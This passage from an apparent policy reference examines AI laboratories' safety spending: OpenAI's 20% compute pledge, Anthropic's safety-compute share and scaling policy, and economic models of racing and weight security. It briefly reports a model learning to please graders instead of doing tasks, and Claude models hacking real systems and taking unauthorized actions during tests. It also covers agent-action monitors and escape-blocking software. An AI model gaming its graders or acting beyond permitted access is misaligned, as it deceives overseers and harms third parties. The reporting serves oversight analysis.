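Half a dozen people familiar with the safety team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to the promised share. Its compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

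Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the team's access to compute depended on the influence of the person requesting it.

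Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team into its broader research.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said safety work had to grow to match the stakes of each new model. Later in 2024 the company told US senators that it still upheld the commitment, which it described as dedicating, over several years, at least 20% of the compute it had secured. It said it had always meant this compute for safety work across the company. That purpose is broader than the one in the 2023 announcement, which treated the safety of current products as separate work.

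Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had left or lost their team, so they may have had grievances. But they risked their jobs or shares by talking, Leike said much the same under his own name, and OpenAI has never published figures that contradict them.

A low share in the first year does not prove that OpenAI underinvested, since its plan needed most of the compute late, once there was an automated researcher to run. A team of 25 might also have struggled to use a fifth of the company's chips well. But the team had asked for more compute than it got, and one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. It is unknown how much those ideas would have reduced the risk, so the test from the start of this reference cannot show whether OpenAI underinvested.

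Each quarter, OpenAI's executives could use the promised compute elsewhere without penalty to the company, much as PG&E could keep money approved for inspections. A one-way balancing account would have removed that option.

### How a fifth becomes one percent

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute in July 2023 and sets 20 aside for safety for four years. As the laboratory buys more chips, those 20 units become a smaller share of its total.

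| Date | Total doubles every year | Total doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | 20% |
| July 2024 | 10% | 5% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 1.25% |
| July 2026 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| July 2027 | 1.25% | 0.08% |

Both growth rates are plausible. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent a year earlier, which is equivalent to doubling every six months. Spending is only a rough guide to physical compute, and few laboratories grew as fast.

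Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and reserves 20 of them for safety research for four years. If its total compute doubles every year, it uses about 2,160 unit-years over that period, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. The reserved units supply 80 of these, or 3.7%. Reserving a fifth of the laboratory's compute as it grew would have supplied over 400.

The other readings of the pledge are weaker still. At 5 units a year, safety would get about 3.5% of the compute in the first year. If the laboratory gives 2 units in each of the first three years and 14 in the last, it keeps the promise with just over 1% of its fourth-year compute. Nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the promise. At this rate of growth, the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% in the first year is too low for the first two readings but fits the last one.

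A laboratory could avoid all this by naming a share of the compute it uses each quarter and reporting the result each quarter.

### Safety shares in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development led by AI systems took about 12%.

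The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. From the company's stock market filing, he calculates that at least 73% went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, though this includes free users and internal use. If research takes between 60% and 73% of compute, safety research takes about 4% of the total. Software that screens customers' requests for dangerous uses probably falls outside the 6%, because it runs alongside the service to customers.

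The estimate covers one week and relies on what Gan describes as best-effort labels. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total safety effort. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's reasoning may use almost no compute, while one large training run can take thousands of chips for weeks.

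Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its numbers would shift if laboratories agreed to slow down together. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these numbers.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Gan cites outside estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these do not separate safety from other research and development. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its 2023 promise or whether Anthropic's 6% is high or low for the industry.

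### Why a safety share is hard to check

Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute in a month. It uses 600 for research and development, 350 to serve customers, and 50 to screen their requests. Of the 600, 30 go to pure safety research and 60 to work that makes models both safer and more useful.

- Pure safety research is 3% of all compute.
- It is 5% of research and development.
- With the mixed work, safety is 15% of research and development.
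- With the mixed work and the screening, it is 14% of all compute.

The lab could honestly publish any of these figures. It could also raise its figure from one year to the next by changing the definition, without giving safety research any more compute.

Work that serves both safety and capabilities is the hardest to classify. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers train it further by rewarding good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. An auditor would have to divide the compute for a single training run between the two purposes, and there is no correct way to do that.

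Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy for a perfect rule. They would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, because a company under a limit will reframe its projects to escape the limit. This makes sense for a cap on capability research, but under a minimum share of compute for safety, the same rule would exclude useful safety work that also improves a model and give researchers a reason to avoid such work.

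Compute can also move between budgets. When OpenAI moved specialists in catastrophic risks into the teams that build its systems, the compute for their experiments could have moved to those teams' budgets. A count by department would then show a drop in compute for safety research. A count taken in a single week can also mislead, because safety's share of compute falls if a large training run starts that week, even if every safety experiment continues.

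Anthropic says in its filing that it plans and assesses its compute as one pool "rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that laboratories do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

### Proposals for minimum shares

Several researchers want to replace voluntary pledges with a required minimum. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes the option of requiring, for example, 70% of compute to go to serving customers and 25% to safety research that outsiders can inspect. That would leave 5% for everything else, so it would mainly slow the development of more capable models.

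The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) made a milder proposal on the forum LessWrong, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Laboratories would commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The share would then rise as models improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index.

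The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The threshold comes from a rough calculation of damage. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far caused $3 billion to $6 billion in damage and the worst nuclear accident $700 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Going from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, which would multiply the AI attack's damage by nearly 150, to $440 billion to $880 billion.

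ptd calls this heavily simplified, and the nuclear comparison is particularly weak. A reactor's safety budget buys pumps, walls and backup generators whose purpose engineers understand, and it reflects decades of regulation. It gives no indication of how much alignment research is worth buying. ptd also admits that 25% is too little so late, because one forecast puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 points. The case for the proposal is that companies might accept it, and that it would establish the practice of tying safety spending to capability.

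Any of these rules needs someone to check the numbers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. He wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and outside auditors to verify those reports.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work:

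1. The company logs every job with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects it did not count as capability research, chosen at random.
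4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They also want companies to publish their compute totals where false statements carry legal liability, such as in financial reports. In their made-up example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, safety research rises from 4% to 11%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

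Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, such as misclassifying projects or using outside compute. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means six percentage points, it would hardly matter for a cap that cuts capability research from 64% to 19%. But Anthropic's entire safety share was about 6% of its research compute, so the same error could prevent auditors from telling whether a laboratory had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

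The largest objection to a minimum share is that it measures an input, hours of compute, rather than results. A laboratory could meet a 25% rule with badly designed experiments, or by rerunning old ones on larger models. It would also have a reason to choose safety projects that use many chips over projects that use fewer but might teach it more. Railtrack's regulator had the same problem when it tracked how much the company spent because it had no agreed mileage of track to check. A minimum compute share also would not have required OpenAI to run its monitors on the July 2026 tests.

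Measures closer to results also have problems. Anthropic's September report also described how closely the company oversees its AI agents. IT之家 reports that a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August, and that a second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which staff review about 50. These figures show that the monitors run, but not how many dangerous actions they miss. A laboratory could measure that by planting known bad actions and counting how many the monitors catch.

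Kaplan considers limits based on capability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each laboratory commit not to train a model past a certain capability level until the laboratory can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The level would depend partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not require sorting research into safety and capability, but Kaplan warns that text prediction has drawbacks as a basis for it.

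Government policy has so far not set a share of compute that companies must devote to safety research. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, with independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. According to Gan, the accord requires no compute for safety research. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. The auditors could also check whether companies meet a required share of compute for safety research, if someone set one.

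### Should customers or researchers give up the compute?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare taking extra safety compute from serving customers with taking it from making models more capable.

He considers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator's choice may not reduce the value customers receive during the period by more than 11.5% or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

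The danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, k is the risk of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives S more time to grow. Adding up the hazard over the period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

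In Gan's model, safety research with the starting 5% share of compute produces enough learning to halve the danger every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

When customers supply all the extra compute, the results are as follows.

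| Allocation | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares throughout | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Higher safety share throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change during the period | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | The remainder | 51% |

Customers lose the same 11.5% in every row except the first, where they lose nothing. Spending early is better because knowledge gained at the start lowers the danger in every later month, and because customers lose less while compute is still scarce and models are weaker. Making the same sacrifice earlier is worth almost seven percentage points.

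These probabilities come from a calibration and are not forecasts. Gan took the starting 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and, following the same example, set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research is useful, so its results cannot be evidence for that. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the twelve-stage plan lowers the probability to 14%. In both cases the plan removes a little under half of H, so the final probability depends mostly on the starting probability.

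Whether the extra safety compute should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much compute customers can use after the period ends, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use the freed compute immediately, a delay would hurt them more than giving up compute now, so the extra should come from them. If they cannot, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is where customers could use about 63.5% of all compute after the period. At this budget, the source matters less than the timing, because the plan that takes compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best plan that also cuts research.

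Whatever customers can use later, capability research becomes the better source of extra safety compute if it starts with more than about 64% of compute, or if customers may lose more than about 30% of their services. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. He acknowledges that the 73% also covers free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

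The model leaves out much of what makes laboratories underinvest. Gan's regulator can see and enforce every allocation, the laboratory has no goals of its own, and competition enters only through the 12-month limit. A real laboratory that gives up research compute has to consider what its competitors will do. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the period. In a test where the danger continued afterward, a fixed allocation under the same budget left the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

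Gan also asked how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works, using 13 assumptions about it. In the ten where safety work did not also make models more capable, a fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice at the 11.5% budget. In the other three, the loss could reach 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed compute. Knowing in advance whether safety work also made models more capable would have removed the loss, but knowing whether it was unproductive would not have changed it. Regulators would therefore gain most from finding out which safety projects also advance capability, which is the hardest part of an audit.

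## Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised an amount of compute for safety research, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named the safeguards that more dangerous models would need and said it would stop building such models if the safeguards were not ready. A laboratory that keeps this promise cannot put off safety work for long, because a missing safeguard holds up its next product. Anthropic put the first demanding set of safeguards in place in May 2025. In February 2026, before it had to meet a harder set, it dropped the pledge.

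### Safeguards before capability

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that biologists use for dangerous germs.

- ASL-1 models clearly pose no risk of catastrophe. A chess program is an example.
- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be of practical use to an attacker. Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at this level.
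- ASL-3 models would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.
- ASL-4 and higher levels had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

By catastrophe, Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

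Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that attackers without government backing were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic could release such a model, experts had to try and fail to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic pledged to pause if it became able to build a stronger model before it had the matching safeguards. In a footnote, it ruled out treating a dangerous model as acceptable because competitors' models were just as dangerous. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

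In the worked example at the start, a firm saves $20 million a year by skipping a safeguard and will probably see no accident for decades. Under a pledge like Anthropic's, skipping the safeguard would delay the firm's next model. If the safeguard takes three months to build and each month of delay costs $100 million, the firm loses $300 million. Its managers can foresee that loss without estimating the probability of a rare disaster.

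The pledge's weakness is that Anthropic wrote the rule, judged its own compliance, and could change the rule. It could move its deadline more easily than Congress moved the railroads' deadline for automatic braking. A company will keep such a pledge only while breaking it would cost more than the delay. If broken trust would cost $1 billion, the company would accept a $300 million delay. If the company then grows tenfold and the same delay costs $3 billion, it would break the pledge unless broken trust would now cost more than that.

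The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

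### The stronger security standard of May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons. Anthropic therefore adopted the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, unlike most of the organizations in the earlier cases.

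Some of the new safeguards limited what users could do. Separate AI models screened requests and answers and blocked help with biological weapons. Others protected the weights. Sensitive actions needed approval from two people, and Anthropic capped how much data could leave its systems. The cap works because weights are very large files. If a model's weights take up two trillion bytes and a thief can send out only 100,000 bytes a second, copying them takes 231 days, which gives the security team time to notice. (These numbers are an illustration, and Anthropic's own limit may differ.)

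On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's restrictions, than through theft. It added that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

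One thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument depends on how unlikely such a theft is, which Anthropic did not estimate. The timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard to match the security it had ready. Or staff may have read the wording closely as a release approached and found that it required more than they had intended. In either case, Anthropic changed the standard instead of meeting it as written, which a company bound by someone else's standard could not have done.

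### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing staff to build better filters and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The company also said the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at "reasonable costs", but it expected the next levels to be much harder.

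The main reason was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

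Another was that danger turned out to be hard to measure. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test this, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large panel of experts, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early or act too late if they wait for proof.

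Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to underrate its models' danger, because a high rating could have forced it to pause.

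The 2026 policy differs from the original in four main ways.

| | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic may pause, or publish its reasons for going ahead |
| Protection of weights from states | Required at higher levels, with details to follow | Recommended for the whole industry, but not promised by Anthropic alone |
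| Competitors' dangerous models | No excuse for a dangerous model of its own | May form part of the case for going ahead, if the board and an oversight trust approve |
| Future safety work | A condition for training stronger models | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards. Neither condition covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation the company expects. Both apply only to models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has had trouble defining that threshold, and revised it in April 2026 and again in July.

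### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an open admission to a promise it would not keep. They also liked the new Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, and they also cover models used only inside the company when those models pose significant extra risk.

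They remained worried that a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm than breaking a pledge would have, and that other companies would weaken their promises without adding any reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new policy did not require the company to do anything in response.

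Others objected to the broken promise itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the revision as a question of trust. Although the escape clause existed from the start, people had good reason to take the pledge seriously because Anthropic had advertised it to a government as the policy's most notable feature.

Competition is a reason to keep training while rivals do, but not a reason to avoid committing to a safety budget, because hiring security engineers costs money but need not delay a model. Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. A minimum budget would be weaker than the old pledge, since a company can spend money without getting results, but rivals' behavior would give Anthropic much less reason to abandon it.

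### What Anthropic paused in 2026

Anthropic did interrupt its work several times that year, for reasons that had little to do with the pledge. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them, and flagged more than 10% as faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both episodes.

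The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Teams could return to their old work only when they met strict criteria, and most had returned by early summer.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside organization. The organization had mistakenly left internet access on, though the models had been told they had none. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

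Anthropic responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, while staff built software that blocks an escape attempt before it runs. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable and verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions".

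Anthropic made the April effort two months after dropping its pledge, which is evidence against the view that safety spending depends on one. But the company admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. Its engineers had strengthened the systems that protect Anthropic's property and its customers' data, but left a weakness in tests where a failure would hurt third parties. OpenAI had likewise noticed attacks on its own systems sooner than attacks on others, though Anthropic's staff may simply have overlooked tests that took place outside the company.

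Anthropic has allowed a more thorough outside review than OpenAI did. METR's first agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI's reviewers had six days on site.

### How competition changes safety spending

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge depends on a claim about its rivals, and economists have built models that bear on that claim. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they don't measure how strong the effects are at real laboratories. On the sums at stake, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions, and that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years.

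#### Speed against safety

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume that being first to build human-level AI is enormously valuable, that a catastrophe would hurt every firm whether or not it joined the race, and that resources spent on speed cannot go to safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and the chance of disaster rises. They also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good.

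An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to race. The winner gains 110, and each firm loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 10% if one firm races and 12% if both do. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. The table gives one firm's expected result.

| | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays out | 0 | −100 |
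| Firm races | +10 | −65 |

Racing is better for each firm whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each expects to lose 65 when both could have lost nothing.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. This gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's fear that rivals would carry on. Anthropic could reply that if the careful firms stop, the remaining ones may be fewer but more reckless. The result also depends on competitors believing the commitment, and a policy that the company can revise by itself is a weak commitment.

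The model's implications for regulation are mixed. Restricting computing power does not always help, because when there are few firms, extra resources can let each devote more to safety as well as speed. A government project that put safety first could lead private firms to be more careful.

#### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each choose whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. Testing gives an imperfect warning, while a release shows everyone whether the product is safe. The first firm to release wins a larger market share. If its product causes a disaster, a firm pays for only part of the damage. Because the firms build similar systems, a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely.

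Choi and colleagues first ask when a single firm with no rivals would choose the right moment. It does so when

harm to others ÷ the firm's own liability = benefit to customers ÷ the firm's profit

In the worked example, the firm pays $1 billion of a $5 billion loss, so the left side is 4. The firm releases at the right time if customers gain $4 for every $1 of its profit, and too early if they gain less. If they gain more, it waits too long, because it bears a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

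Two firms can release at the wrong time even when this condition holds. If testing is perfect, nobody learns anything extra from an early release, and the two firms together would earn most by waiting, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. The temptation grows with the advantage of being first and with the similarity of the two systems. When the systems are similar, a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and to lose customers to that rival if it waits.

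When testing is poor, both firms may instead wait, even though they would do better as a pair to release. Releasing the product is the best way to learn whether it is safe, and each firm would rather its rival take that risk. As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from rushing to release it, to waiting too long, to rightly not releasing it at all because the danger is too high.

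The free-riding result suggests that laboratories have some reason to let others find the dangers first. But it depends on the assumption that a firm can prevent any further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That is roughly true for a faulty chatbot, but not for some other AI risks, such as stolen model weights.

#### Everyday errors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for ordinary mistakes. In its model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can each reduce errors by paying for more safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

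Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits, because an agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because it bargains over its fees and so collects only part of the value its safety work creates for the agencies. Legal minimum standards raise safety spending in the model, though very strict ones can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

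Tsoy limits his model to frequent, low-impact errors, whose number falls predictably as training data grows. Frontier laboratories are in the provider's position, so the market may lead them to invest too little even in preventing these everyday errors. For catastrophes, the agencies also lose most of their motive to invest. A travel agency can win customers by making fewer booking mistakes, but few customers will choose it because its supplier's model is less likely to help someone build a weapon.

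### Protecting model weights from theft

Security for model weights is probably the safety budget most exposed to these pressures. Theft may go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Much of the harm would fall on whoever the thief attacked with the model. The precautions also slow researchers every day, because they lose direct access to files and have to wait for approvals. The budget's one advantage is that the weights are also a valuable trade secret, which gives the company some reason of its own to protect them.

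RAND grades a laboratory's security by the strongest attacker that it could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is aimed at thieves without state backing, so it is closest to RAND's SL3. Since May 2025, however, it has excluded sophisticated insiders, although SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry once models can help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe, or can dramatically speed up AI research. According to Williams and Freund, this was the company's own ASL-4 security standard under the previous policy.

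Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers in April 2026 gives a rough idea of what going further would cost. The engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year and the average reassignment lasted three months, the salaries came to about $19 million. Delaying new features and taking researchers off their usual work probably cost much more.

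### How much is it worth spending to prevent a theft?

Tsoy's formula for safety costs is the same as one that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 to work out how much a company should spend on information security. In their model, v is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra, L is the loss from a breach, and z is the extra spending. Spending lowers the probability to

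v ÷ (1 + az)^b

where a and b describe how well the money works. The company chooses z to minimize its spending plus its remaining expected loss. The best choice satisfies (1 + az)^(b+1) = a·b·v·L, and from this one can show that

best spending ≤ (b ÷ (b + 1))^(b+1) × expected loss

The multiplier is 25% when b is 1 and 30% when b is 2. As b grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for a second family of formulas. A company facing a 60% chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $60 million, so by this rule it should spend at most about $22 million.

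The rule assumes that each extra dollar buys a little less protection than the one before, which isn't true of some safeguards. If a thief can use any one of ten routes, nearly all the protection may come from closing the last one. A $50 million program that closed all ten and removed the whole 60% risk would prevent an expected loss of $60 million, so it would be worth buying even though it costs 83% of that loss.

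The 37% figure is also a share of whatever loss the company counts. Suppose the theft would cost the company $100 million and other people another $900 million. If the company counts both, the expected loss is $600 million, and the ceiling rises from $22 million to $221 million.

The best spending rises too. Suppose b is 1 and the first $10 million of spending halves the probability of theft.

| | Counting the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
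|---|---|---|
| Best spending | $14.5 million | $67.5 million |
| Remaining probability of theft | 24.5% | 7.7% |
| Spending plus everyone's remaining expected loss | $259 million | $145 million |

By spending only what suits itself, the company leaves society $114 million worse off.

The gap between what a company spends on security and what would be best for society can be wider against a state, because a determined attacker makes each dollar of defense less effective. Suppose it takes $100 million to halve the probability of theft. The company's first dollar then saves it only 60 cents, so it spends nothing, while the best spending for society is $145 million. This is one possible explanation for why Anthropic moved state-level security from its promises to its recommendations. The example does not fit Anthropic exactly, since the April effort was partly a response to well-resourced attackers,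 but it suggests that a laboratory acting in its own interest will stop spending well before its weights are safe from them.

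## Penalties and duties for AI laboratories in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the rule and judged its own compliance. Three laws now bind frontier laboratories. The European Union's AI Act has set duties for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The two American laws let developers choose their own safeguards and cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, it relied on older, much more general laws.

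### Who must do what, and by when

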